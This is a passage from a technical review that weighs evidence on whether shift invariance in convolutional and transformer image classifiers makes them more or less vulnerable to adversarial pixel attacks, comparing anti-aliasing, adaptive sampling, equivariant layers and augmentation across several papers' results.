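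Preact-ResNet-18 with ordinary downsampling scored 7.15% in 2022 but 68.75% in the 2023 paper. That paper doesn't state the budget for its CIFAR-10 attacks, so a smaller budget may explain the difference. The training recipe may also explain it, since it included label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels) and stronger weight decay. Either way, choices unrelated to downsampling changed the score far more than anti-aliasing did.

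### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

FLC pooling had a much larger effect in adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack uses the whole budget in one step, whereas PGD takes many small steps. FGSM therefore needs only one gradient per image, which makes training faster. An epoch took Grabinski and colleagues 27 seconds with FGSM and 115 seconds with PGD.

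Using FGSM for adversarial training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's robustness to multi-step attacks collapses partway through training, often to nearly zero, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. The network has learned to correctly classify the image that a full-length FGSM step produces, but other perturbations within the budget still fool it. A common remedy is early stopping, where researchers regularly test the network with a multi-step attack and end training when its accuracy drops.

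The results below are percentages for Preact-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures gives the consistency of normally trained networks. The other columns are for networks trained with FGSM and attacked with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Downsampling | Consistency | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.48 | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | – | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 |
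| Blur pooling | 86.19 | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive blur pooling | 91.47 | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet pooling | – | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 |
| FLC pooling | 94.46 | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 |

FGSM barely reduced the ordinary network's accuracy, from 90.81% to 90.37%, but PGD reduced it to 0.16%. With FLC pooling, the network kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Grabinski and colleagues found a similar result (38.37%) in a wider ResNet.

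Much of the gap between 0.00% and 36.69% arises because the network with ordinary downsampling collapsed during training. A collapsed network is a poor baseline, because the same architecture can do far better with another training method. When the ordinary network did not collapse, the advantage of FLC pooling was small. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.40% with FLC pooling and 11.13% with ordinary downsampling. In the 2023 experiments of Grabinski and colleagues, the accuracy of Preact-ResNet-18 under PGD was 33.15% with FLC pooling and 32.52% with ordinary downsampling.

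Training with multi-step PGD is a fairer baseline because it seldom collapses in this way. Grabinski and colleagues trained an ordinary network with PGD and the FLC network with FGSM. The ordinary network had slightly higher robust accuracy (40.35% against 38.41%) and slightly lower clean accuracy (83.11% against 84.81%). They label both robust accuracies as AutoAttack results, but 38.41% is the FLC network's PGD score in their main comparison, so 40.35% is probably a PGD score too. FLC pooling thus gave nearly the same robust accuracy as multi-step training in less than a third of the time. This is useful in practice, but it does not show that anti-aliased networks are more robust than ordinary ones when both train successfully.

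The ImageNet results are similar. A ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training had 27.29% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255. Two ordinary ResNet-50s trained with multi-step attacks had 29.22% and 34.96%.

FLC pooling does not always prevent the collapse either. When Grabinski and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-50 three times with FGSM, the networks with FLC pooling averaged 29.69% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 11.81 points. This spread suggests that at least one run collapsed partly or completely. The networks with ASAP averaged 37.62%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

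Grabinski and colleagues found in earlier work that robust networks alias less in their downsampling layers than fragile ones. They also observed that aliasing increases when a network collapses during FGSM training. The aliasing could cause the collapse or result from it. If networks that cannot alias in these layers also collapse occasionally, then such aliasing is not necessary for collapse.

Shift invariance explains the stability even less well. Adaptive blur pooling, which learns to vary its blur with the content of the feature map, raised consistency by five points, but the network still collapsed as completely as the ordinary one. Grabinski and colleagues attribute such failures to the aliasing that remains after blurring. The comparison is imperfect because the consistency scores come from normally trained networks, and adversarial training may change how the networks rank.

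Ordinary blur pooling did not raise consistency in this test, although Zhang introduced it for that purpose. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that it works better on images larger than CIFAR-10's. On CIFAR-100, blur pooling slightly raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 11.13% to 12.43%, while adaptive blur pooling lowered it to 6.05%. The adaptive version was also less accurate under FGSM (9.77%) than under PGD (18.68%). This is a warning sign of masked gradients, so its PGD score is unreliable.

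Single-step attacks are also a poor test of normally trained networks, because they can suggest a large gain in robustness where there is almost none. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, FLC pooling raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under FGSM from 36.00% to 59.05%. Under APGD, it raised accuracy only from 0.07% to 0.53%. The highest APGD accuracy of any anti-aliased network in the study by Grabinski and colleagues was 1.32%.

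The perturbations fit the example of the eight pixels. Grabinski and colleagues found that AutoAttack produced mostly high-frequency patterns against the FGSM-trained network without FLC pooling, but changed the larger structure of the image when the network used it. Because FLC pooling removes high frequencies, the attack had to use slower variations, which the pooling lets through.

### Reducing aliasing in every layer

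Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reduced aliasing in the non-linear steps as well as in the downsampling. A polynomial of degree 4 closely approximates ReLU for typical inputs, and it raises the highest frequency in a signal at most fourfold. They used this to choose how much to blur and enlarge a feature map around each ReLU so that the grid could represent most of the frequencies that ReLU adds. They also blurred the feature maps before every strided step.

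Because an attacker looks for extreme inputs, on which the approximation may fail, they changed ReLU too. Their QReLU is

QReLU(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0)

where Z is a channel of the feature map and Z_q is the value below which 40% of its entries lie. If Z_q is −0.5, for example, the function adds 0.5 to every entry before it replaces the negative ones with zero. At least 60% of the entries therefore pass through with nothing but a constant added, which limits how much the step can distort the signal.

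The table gives their results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The l-infinity budgets are in grey levels, so 8 means 8/255. The l2 budgets use the same numbers but on a different scale. "Blurred input" is an ordinary network with a single blur applied to its input.

| Network | Clean | l-infinity 2 | l-infinity 4 | l-infinity 8 | l2 2 | l2 4 | l2 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
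| Ordinary | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 8.88 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Blurred input | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 | 30.49 | 4.83 | 0.11 |
| Anti-aliased | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 | 67.38 | 37.23 | 14.43 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58 | 74.66 | 63.85 | 42.08 | 69.07 | 50.96 | 22.28 |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 82.95 | 74.20 | 62.63 | 39.50 | 74.64 | 62.73 | 38.29 |

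Without adversarial training, anti-aliasing raised robust accuracy at the smallest l-infinity budget from 11.73% to 61.67%, a far larger gain than FLC pooling gave at half the budget. Clean accuracy fell by six points, and robust accuracy was only 5.65% at the usual budget of 8/255. The drop in clean accuracy was much larger on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-pixel-wide photographs, where the ResNet-50 fell from 66.61% to 48.53%.

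The cause of the gain is less clear. Part of it comes from discarding fine detail, since a single blur at the input raised robust accuracy to 29.66%. QReLU also contributed in the ResNet-50, where blurring without it did clearly worse than the two together, but in VGG-11, a smaller network, blurring alone did about as well. QReLU reduces distortion, but it also makes the network more nearly linear, which could affect robustness for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

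Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not measure consistency. Their anti-aliased networks were probably more shift-invariant than the ordinary ones, since anti-aliasing usually has that effect. But one of their results suggests that the gain in robustness came mainly from filtering out fine patterns near the input, not from invariance. They divided each network into five blocks and anti-aliased only the first few. Two or three blocks were enough to reach or nearly reach maximum robustness in all but one case, even though the strided layers in later blocks still aliased and so limited shift invariance.

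Both networks in the last two rows of the table were trained with PGD, which allows the comparison missing from the FGSM experiments. Anti-aliasing raised robust accuracy from 22.28% to 38.29% under l2 attacks at the largest budget, but lowered it from 42.08% to 39.50% under l-infinity attacks. In all four combinations of network and dataset, the anti-aliased network scored higher at the largest l2 budget and between 1.0 and 3.3 points lower at the largest l-infinity budget, a loss that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba consider minimal.

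They suggest that adversarial training had partly overfitted to l-infinity attacks, the only kind it used. Another possible reason, illustrated by the eight-pixel example, is that striding reduces the l2 norm of the perturbation an attacker needs but not its l-infinity norm. On either explanation, anti-aliasing has little effect on l-infinity robustness once both networks have been trained with PGD. This is evidence against a strong link between shift invariance and vulnerability, but it does not show that invariance makes networks safer.

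### Whether masked gradients inflate the scores

Some of the l2 results look too good. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet with two anti-aliased blocks, accuracy was 57.01% without a perturbation, and a single-step l2 attack lowered it only to 56.30%, 55.73% and 54.43% at budgets of 2, 4 and 8. Quadrupling the budget barely strengthened the attack, so the gradients it followed may have been useless.

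Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba rule out gradient masking because their modifications are fully differentiable and work the same way during training and evaluation. They argue that the network could not have trained properly with masked gradients. But the CIFAR-10 network in which Croce and Hein found masked gradients had trained without difficulty. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and the network learns most from images on which the loss is still high. An attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, often on images that the network already classifies with near certainty, where that gradient can vanish.

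Even so, the flat curves are weak evidence of gradient masking, because the ordinary ResNet-50 has a similar curve. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the single-step l2 attack fell only from 60.67% to 41.59% between the smallest and largest budgets, while PGD reduced it to zero. A gradient describes the loss only close to the image, so one long step in its direction is a weak attack. PGD was also stronger than the single-step attack in every comparison, as it should be when gradients are informative.

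The PGD results on TinyImageNet are more suspicious. For the same anti-aliased and adversarially trained ResNet-50, accuracy under l2 PGD fell only from 54.98% to 47.10% as the perturbation budget quadrupled. Either the network is unusually robust to l2 perturbations or the attack was too weak to find the ones that fool it. AutoAttack would help to decide which, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only FGSM and PGD. Until someone runs stronger attacks on these networks, their robust accuracies are best read as possibly loose upper bounds, except for the ordinary network's zeros, which no attack could lower.

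### Shift invariance without anti-aliasing

Anti-aliasing changes both the network's shift invariance and its sensitivity to high frequencies. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) separates these effects. APS compares the possible sets of sampling positions, such as the odd and even positions in a row, and keeps the set whose values have the largest norm, rather than always sampling at the same positions. After a shift, the same set of values still has the largest norm, so the output keeps the same values. Chaman and Dokmanić note that anti-aliasing is therefore not strictly necessary for shift invariance.

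In the eight-pixel example, APS keeps the four values of 104 before and after the one-pixel shift, so its output no longer depends on position. But the output is still 104, whereas the blur would give 100, so the attack works as well as it did on the ordinary layer. A network can therefore be exactly invariant to circular shifts and still have the weakness that aliasing creates.

This makes APS a useful control. If shift invariance itself reduces robustness, networks with APS should be less robust than otherwise identical networks with ordinary striding. If aliasing reduces robustness instead, the two should be about equally robust, and networks with a low-pass filter should be more robust than either.

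Saha and Gokhale (2024), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, measured shift invariance and adversarial robustness for several kinds of pooling. Their method, TIPS, also starts from the possible sets of positions but outputs a weighted mixture of all of them, with weights that a small network computes from the feature map. The table gives percentage accuracy and consistency for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Standard shifts, unlike circular ones, lose the pixels that leave the frame. None of the networks was trained on shifted images.

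| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Consistency, circular shifts | Consistency, standard shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 91.43 | 90.18 | 87.43 |
| Blur pooling | 94.29 | 98.27 | 91.04 |
| APS | 94.02 | 100.00 | 92.89 |
| TIPS | 95.75 | 100.00 | 98.38 |

Blur pooling clearly raised consistency here but not in Grabinski and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, so its effect depends on the network and the testing procedure.

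Saha and Gokhale report that networks with TIPS also withstood adversarial attacks better than networks with earlier shift-invariant pooling. The most consistent design was therefore also more robust, the opposite of what a general link between shift invariance and vulnerability would predict. But TIPS differs from APS in other ways too. It adds trainable weights and two extra training objectives, one of which teaches the network to undo shifts, and it raises clean accuracy. It also mixes the sets of positions by averaging them, which weakens high frequencies (with equal weights, this is exactly average pooling). The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of shift invariance from that of anti-aliasing, whereas comparing APS with plain striding would.

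Newer designs reach perfect consistency by other means. The downsampling layer in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* achieved 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 in four ResNets, as APS did. The paper's robustness experiments use out-of-distribution perturbations, which are not chosen to make a particular network err, so they do not test the 2021 claim.

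### Robustness to worst-case shifts

Several papers on anti-aliasing report an "adversarial accuracy" against attacks that can only shift the image, not perturb its pixels. The tester tries every shift in a fixed set and counts an image as correct only if the network labels all the shifted versions correctly. This test is stricter than measuring consistency under random shifts, because a single misclassified shift counts as a failure.

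Alias-free networks do very well on it. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that none of its layers alias. The main obstacle was the non-linear step, because functions such as ReLU create frequencies without any upper limit, and no finite increase in resolution can hold them all. The researchers replaced it with a polynomial of degree 2, whose effect on frequencies has a limit. Squaring a wave, for instance, doubles its frequency:

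sin²(t) = (1 − cos 2t)/2

Raising the resolution of the feature map by half before applying the polynomial is then enough, because any remaining aliasing affects only frequencies that the following filter removes. The resulting network is provably invariant to circular shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel.

On ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt had a clean accuracy of 82.12%, which fell to 73.65% when the attacker could choose the worst of all half-pixel shifts up to about 31 pixels in each direction. The alias-free version scored 81.04% in both cases. A ConvNeXt with APS kept its accuracy of 82.11% under whole-pixel shifts but fell to 79.68% under half-pixel shifts. Under shifts by finer fractions of a pixel, it fell to 76.31%, slightly below the ordinary network's 77.82%.

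*Alias-Free ViT* applies the same ideas to a vision transformer. Standard attention is not shift-equivariant, so the design uses attention that compares channels with one another over the whole image, which gives the same result when the image shifts. For the larger of two models, accuracy under the worst shift of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps, rose from 71.3% to 81.1%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (82.0% to 81.8%). This model kept the usual non-linear function because a polynomial reduced its accuracy considerably, so its consistency on half-pixel shifts is 99.4% rather than 100%.

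For an exactly invariant network, worst-case shift accuracy equals clean accuracy because every shift yields the same output. The score therefore doesn't measure robustness to pixel perturbations. The convolutional network that Singla and colleagues trained on the two dots would score perfectly on any circular-shift test, yet a perturbation of length 1/√d changes its classification. Michaeli and colleagues cite the 2021 paper's warning about such attacks, but their main experiments use shifts, including shifts of blurred or noisy images, rather than PGD.

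The guarantee also covers only circular shifts. For shifts of up to ten pixels that imitate a moving camera, the alias-free ConvNeXt's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the ordinary version's and 2 points higher than that of the version with APS. These advantages are much smaller than with half-pixel circular shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss found that neither architectures based on sampling theory nor networks trained on huge datasets with augmented images are fully robust to small, realistic movements of the image.

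## Invariance learned from shifted or rotated training images

Anti-aliasing and adaptive sampling make a network more shift-invariant by changing its layers, which can also affect robustness in other ways. Training on shifted images avoids this problem because the architecture stays the same. If invariance itself reduces robustness, a network that learns it this way should become easier to attack.

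In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) found that augmentation (adding altered copies of the images to the training data) affected translation invariance more than the number of pooling layers or the size of the filters did. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that, for small rotations and shifts, networks trained to be invariant outperformed networks designed to be invariant. Augmentation can also lower accuracy of every kind by making the task harder, or raise it by making the data more varied.

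### A statistical model of the trade-off

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, proved a trade-off between robustness to pixel perturbations and accuracy on rotated or shifted inputs. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has d + 1 values:

X₀ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

X_t = 2c_t·y/√d + noise, for t from 1 to d

The noise is normally distributed with variance 1, and c is a fixed pattern of 1s and −1s. Each X_t alone is almost useless for predicting the label, because 2/√d is tiny compared with the noise. But the sum of the products c_t X_t has mean 2y√d and standard deviation √d, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

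A spatial transformation circularly shifts X₁ through X_d and leaves X₀ in place. Kamath and colleagues take the pattern c from a cyclic error-correcting code, so that a shifted copy of c differs from the original in at least three-eighths of its positions. They prove that the best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on those inputs but at most 85% accurate on shifted ones.

The attacker may change each value by up to 4/√d. This is enough to turn 2c_t·y/√d into −2c_t·y/√d, which makes the weak values look exactly like those of the other class. If S is the accuracy on randomly shifted inputs and A is the robust accuracy, the theorem is

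A ≤ 1 − S(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.6, for instance, a classifier that is right on 90% of shifted inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 40%.

However, the theorem limits accuracy on shifted inputs, not invariance. A classifier that outputs only the sign of X₀ gives the same answer after every shift. If d is larger than 16, the attacker cannot reverse that sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is p. No classifier can do better, because an attacker with half the budget can erase the pattern from all the other values and leave only X₀. The most robust classifier in this model is thus perfectly invariant. Using the weak values is what reduces robustness, which is why the proof can build on an earlier trade-off between accuracy and robustness by Tsipras and colleagues.

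Shifts are also smaller in the model than they usually are in photographs. A shift changes the average of each X_t by at most 4/√d, so an attacker can imitate any shift without exceeding the budget, and S is never lower than A. In a photograph, even a one-pixel shift usually exceeds the budget.

### Training on wider rotations

Kamath and colleagues ran more informative experiments. They trained ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant ones, which apply every filter in four orientations so that a quarter turn of the image changes the features predictably. They widened the range of random rotations in the training data in steps, up to 180 degrees in either direction, and attacked the networks on upright test images using PGD with an l-infinity bound.

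Both kinds of network became more invariant to rotation and easier to attack as the range of training rotations grew. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the robust accuracy of an ordinary network on MNIST fell from around 65% without rotations to 20% with the full range, at an attack budget of 0.3. The average l2 distance to the decision boundary, estimated with the DeepFool attack, fell from about 5 to below 4. MNIST exaggerates this loss of robustness because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network trained on the full range has to give different labels to nearly identical images.

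They also combined rotations with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent for VGG-16. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the last column gives accuracy on test images rotated by a random angle.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 | 92.89 | 33.99 |
| Normal, with rotations | 0.00 | 85.00 | 83.78 |
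| PGD | 44.88 | 80.08 | 33.07 |
| PGD, with rotations | 32.79 | 54.60 | 53.69 |
| PGD, then normal with rotations | 0.00 | 85.46 | 83.99 |
| Normal with rotations, then PGD | 45.80 | 81.03 | 33.19 |
| CuSP | 36.01 | 64.96 | 61.41 |
| Normal with rotations, then CuSP | 37.16 | 66.58 | 63.04 |

Adding rotations to PGD training lowered robust accuracy by 12 percentage points and clean accuracy by 25, so much of the loss in robust accuracy may come from a general loss of accuracy. Of the images the network classified correctly without an attack, it also classified 56% correctly under attack when trained without rotations, and 60% when trained with them. In a ResNet-18, adding rotations raised this share from 57% to 58%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, adding rotations lowered the share from 59% to 48% in VGG-16 and from 62% to 53% in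 the ResNet. The share is an imperfect measure, since a less accurate network may classify only the easy images correctly, and those may also be the hardest to attack. Still, only the TRADES results suggest that rotations reduced robustness beyond the general loss of accuracy.

Fully connected networks followed the same pattern. When Kamath and colleagues added rotations to PGD training, a four-layer network's robust accuracy fell from 28.76% to 19.51% and its clean accuracy from 44.64% to 25.66%. The loss thus doesn't depend on convolution. A stronger attack of this type is unlikely to change the ranking, because PGD with 100 steps lowered the two VGG-16 scores by less than two points each.

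Training in two stages failed because the network lost what it had learned in the first stage. Kamath and colleagues therefore propose a schedule called CuSP, which makes both tasks harder together. The network trains on images that are rotated at random and then attacked. Each time the learning rate drops, the range of rotations grows, for example from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees, and the attack budget grows with it, for example from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255.

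CuSP improved all three accuracies compared with PGD training on the full range of rotations from the start. The architecture and the final range of rotations were the same, so part of the loss came from the difficulty of training, not from a conflict between the two goals. Even a different learning-rate schedule raised the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training with rotations from 32.79% to 34.17%. But the best CuSP network in the table is almost eight points less robust than the network trained with PGD alone. The experiments do not show whether better training could close this gap.

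### Training on wider shifts

There is less evidence on shifts than on rotations. Kamath and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 images shifted horizontally and vertically, with the maximum shift ranging from 10% to 50% of the image width in steps of 10%. As the range grew, the networks became more invariant to shifts and PGD changed their predicted labels more often. The same happened with a ResNet-18 and on the other datasets, but the paper reports the shift results only as curves, without the clean accuracies that helped to interpret the rotation results.

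The curves show how often the label stays the same under attack, whether or not it was originally correct, so a drop in clean accuracy doesn't lower them directly. It could lower them indirectly, because a network that has learned the task less well is likely to make less confident predictions, which are easier to change.

These shifts discarded the pixels that left the frame and filled the gap with black. Moving a picture by half its width and half its height leaves only a quarter of it visible, and an object near the corner it moves toward disappears completely. A network trained on such images has to rely on fragments, which could make it easier to attack even if invariance itself did no harm. Circular shifts would remove this problem because they keep every pixel.

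Kamath and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on shifted images first and then with PGD at 8/255. They report the same trade-off and note that adversarial training undid the gain in invariance. Because the stages came one after the other, the result may reflect forgetting, as it did with rotations. Training with shifts and PGD together would be a more useful comparison.

### Shifts and crops in adversarial training

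Researchers who build robust networks routinely train them on shifted images. The usual recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a border to each training image and crops it back to its original size at a random position, which shifts the picture by a few pixels. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that earlier work had found no gain in the robustness of adversarially trained networks from augmentation beyond this random cropping. The paper revisits that conclusion, and later recipes include larger shifts.

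IDBH, by Li and Spratling, uses an operation called CropShift, which cuts a random part out of an image and places it somewhere else in the frame. IDBH also changes colours and shapes and erases random patches. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) found that it improved robustness over a default of random cropping, flipping and erasing. *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose the alterations for each image, with CropShift, rotation and translation among the options.

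These recipes help mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which often occurs in adversarial training when robust accuracy peaks and then declines on the test images but keeps rising on the training images. With IDBH, this decline almost disappeared in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, where robust accuracy under the stronger of two attacks fell only from 50.66% at the best epoch to 50.00% at the last.

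Training on shifted images can make a network more robust on new images, even if it reduces the margin on training images, because it can also reduce overfitting. The theory behind the 2021 claim describes how far training images can be from the boundary, and requiring the same label for every shifted copy can only reduce the largest possible margin. Robust accuracy, however, is measured on new images. For example, a hypothetical network might withstand attacks on 90% of its training images but only 45% of test images. If training on shifted copies changes these figures to 75% and 50%, the network has become more robust on new images, although it fits its training images less well. In the two-dot problem, the test images are the training images, so there is no overfitting to reduce and nothing offsets the smaller margin.

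None of this shows that the shifts themselves help, because the recipes combine them with other changes. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) comes closer to isolating their effect by removing shear (which slants the image), rotation and translation from AutoAugment, a set of alterations that also includes colour changes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing them raised robust accuracy from 48.11% to 48.80% and clean accuracy from 82.54% to 83.70%. With an additional loss term that the paper proposes, removing them raised robust accuracy from 51.23% to 51.40% and left clean accuracy at 84.94%.

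The spatial alterations therefore slightly reduced robustness, as the 2021 claim would predict, but the differences are small enough to be noise. Clean accuracy also fell or stayed the same with these alterations, so they may have been a poor match for the test images. Because the test removed all three alterations together, it cannot show the effect of translation alone.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) examines images that record many wavelengths at each pixel. Under adversarial training, no single kind of augmentation reliably improved robustness, though rotation gave a marginal gain. Robustness rose steadily as the set of augmentations grew, which suggests that variety matters more than any one alteration. If invariance generally reduced robustness, adding more transformations for the network to ignore should have lowered it. Any such harm was evidently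 smaller than the benefit of more varied data.

### Rotation- and scale-equivariant layers

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) reports that building further symmetries into networks makes them more robust without adversarial training. Its parallel design replaces the first convolutional layer with several branches. One is an ordinary convolution, another applies its filters in four orientations, and a third processes the image at several sizes. The network then concatenates their features. In the cascaded design, the layers follow one another instead. The paper tests networks with four or ten layers against FGSM and PGD attacks.

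The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, in per cent, for parallel networks with different branches added to the ordinary one.

| Budget | No added branch | Scale | Rotation | Rotation and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 21.34 | 24.72 | 29.62 |
| 0.04 | below 1 | 1.38 | 3.81 | 6.04 |

Wang and colleagues also built a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer is rotation-equivariant. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 64.96% at a budget of 0.01, 52.37% at 0.03 and 37.80% at 0.05. An ordinary network with adversarial training scored 67.0%, 54.0% and 42.1%.

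A budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255, at which normally trained networks almost always score near zero. A score of 52% without a defence would be remarkable and would need to be confirmed with a strong attack. Wang and colleagues report neither AutoAttack results nor the number of PGD steps. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, but that does not rule out masked gradients.

The comparison also does not establish what caused the gain. The parallel networks have more branches than the baseline, but Wang and colleagues give no parameter counts and did not report results for a network with several ordinary branches. That control would show whether extra features or combining several feature extractors is enough to improve robustness. Two of their results suggest that equivariance alone is not enough. When they summed the features of the same three branches with learned weights instead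 of concatenating them, accuracy under PGD was almost zero at the larger perturbation budgets. The cascaded network, which also contains equivariant layers, did just as badly.

Part of the scale branch's benefit could also come from removing high frequencies, as in anti-aliased networks, because resizing an image smooths out fine detail.

The branches did not always improve robustness on CIFAR-10C, a version of the dataset with added noise, blur and other corruptions. With a budget of 0.01, average accuracy on these images was 7.28% for the baseline and 13.59% for the network with the rotation branch. The network with both branches had an average accuracy of 2.95%, although it was the most robust on uncorrupted images.

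The theoretical argument doesn't show that rotation equivariance makes a network more robust. It estimates the distance to the boundary in a standard way, dividing the predicted class's lead by the largest gradient of that lead nearby. Wang and colleagues prove that in a rotation-equivariant network this gradient has the same length at an image and at its rotated copies. This makes all the copies equally robust, but not necessarily very robust. For example, the shift-invariant linear classifier for the two dots has the same gradient everywhere and is still easy to fool.

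A second theorem states that the gradient varies little when an image moves towards its transformed copies and much more in other directions. With four orientations, however, the copies are separate images, and no small perturbation leads gradually from one to the next. The proof includes the caveat that equivariance does not restrict how the gradient changes in other directions, which a pixel attack can use.

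### From rotation to translation

The rotation results suggest that learning an invariance may reduce robustness, but how much depends on the transformation. When an invariant linear classifier separates an image from its negative, the greatest possible distance from either image to the decision boundary is the length of the average of all the image's transformed copies. Averaging over quarter turns spreads a white dot over four pixels with a brightness of 1/4 each, so the distance is √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2 at any image size. If all angles are allowed, a dot ten pixels from the centre spreads over a ring of about 63 pixels, and the distance is about 1/8. For circular shifts of a 28×28 image, the distance is 1/28.

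By this calculation, learning shift invariance should reduce robustness more than learning rotation invariance, but in trained networks the reverse may well be true. A convolutional network is already fairly shift-invariant without data augmentation, while the normally trained VGG-16 of Kamath and colleagues classified only 34% of rotated images correctly. Learning full rotation invariance therefore changes the network much more than learning to ignore small shifts. It also helps less on test images, because photographs often show cars off-centre but seldom show them upside down.

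Invariance to shifts and invariance to rotations also come from different parts of a network. In experiments by Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, global pooling made VGG-16 less sensitive to shifts but gave no advantage on images rotated by up to 20 degrees. The baseline and equivariant networks of Wang and colleagues all use convolution, and the study does not vary their shift invariance. Their gains in robustness, even if they hold up under stronger attacks, would therefore not be evidence against the claim about shifts.

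Excessive invariance is a separate problem, in which a classifier keeps its answer even though the true label has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and some networks still labelled it 3. The 2021 claim concerns invariance to shifts, which do not change the true label.

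## Comparisons of trained ResNets, AlexNet and fully connected networks

Besides changing one design feature at a time, Singla and colleagues compared whole architectures that differ in shift invariance after training. On three datasets of photographs, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the less shift-invariant networks were more robust to strong attacks. These networks are closer to those used in practice than the ones trained on dots or MNIST digits, but they differ from one another in so many ways that it is hard to identify the cause of the difference in robustness.

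### Results on the three datasets

Singla and colleagues compared ResNets with the fully connected architectures from their MNIST experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in which each image is labelled with its central digit. They trained the networks for 100 epochs by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at the 50th and 75th epochs. They then ran the same ten-step PGD attacks as on MNIST.

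The ResNets were much more accurate than the fully connected networks without an attack, but less accurate under attack, especially at large budgets. The paper links this to the ResNets' approximate shift invariance but gives no consistency scores for SVHN. Using location also helps on this dataset, because many of its images include parts of neighbouring digits, and only position distinguishes the labelled digit.

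On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues trained AlexNet and five ResNet variants for 200 epochs. They also trained a fully connected network, Sparse-MLP, by a special method. All five ResNets had a consistency above 75%, compared with 34.79% for AlexNet and 29.18% for Sparse-MLP. AlexNet and Sparse-MLP had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attacks grew stronger.

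For ImageNet, the researchers attacked pretrained networks from the PyTorch software library. They took the consistency scores from Zhang, who had measured 78.11% for AlexNet and more than 85% for every other network. AlexNet kept more accuracy than the others under strong attacks. Its consistency scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not comparable, because the datasets have different numbers of classes and the two tests used different shifts.

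### A fully connected network for photographs

In the workshop version of their paper, Singla and colleagues left fully connected networks out of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments because their clean accuracy was too low. AlexNet was therefore the only network in those experiments with low shift invariance. They later added Sparse-MLP, a fully connected network, to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

The training method comes from Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, who wanted to know whether a network could learn the structure of convolution from data. Neyshabur noticed that convolutional networks owe most of their advantage to local connections and less to weight sharing. The method, called β-lasso, therefore pushes a fully connected network to drop most of its connections. Each training step has two parts:

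1. θ ← θ − η(∇L + λ · sign(θ))
2. Set θ to zero if |θ| is smaller than βλ.

Here θ is a weight, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The term with λ pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount. The second part removes weights that have become small, and a removed weight returns only if a single step carries it past the threshold. For example, with η = 0.1, λ = 0.00001 and β = 50, the threshold is 0.0005, so a removed weight needs a gradient above 0.005 to return.

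The table shows the percentage accuracy that Neyshabur reached on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs. The wide fully connected network has as many units in each layer as the convolutional network, which gives it about 256 million weights.

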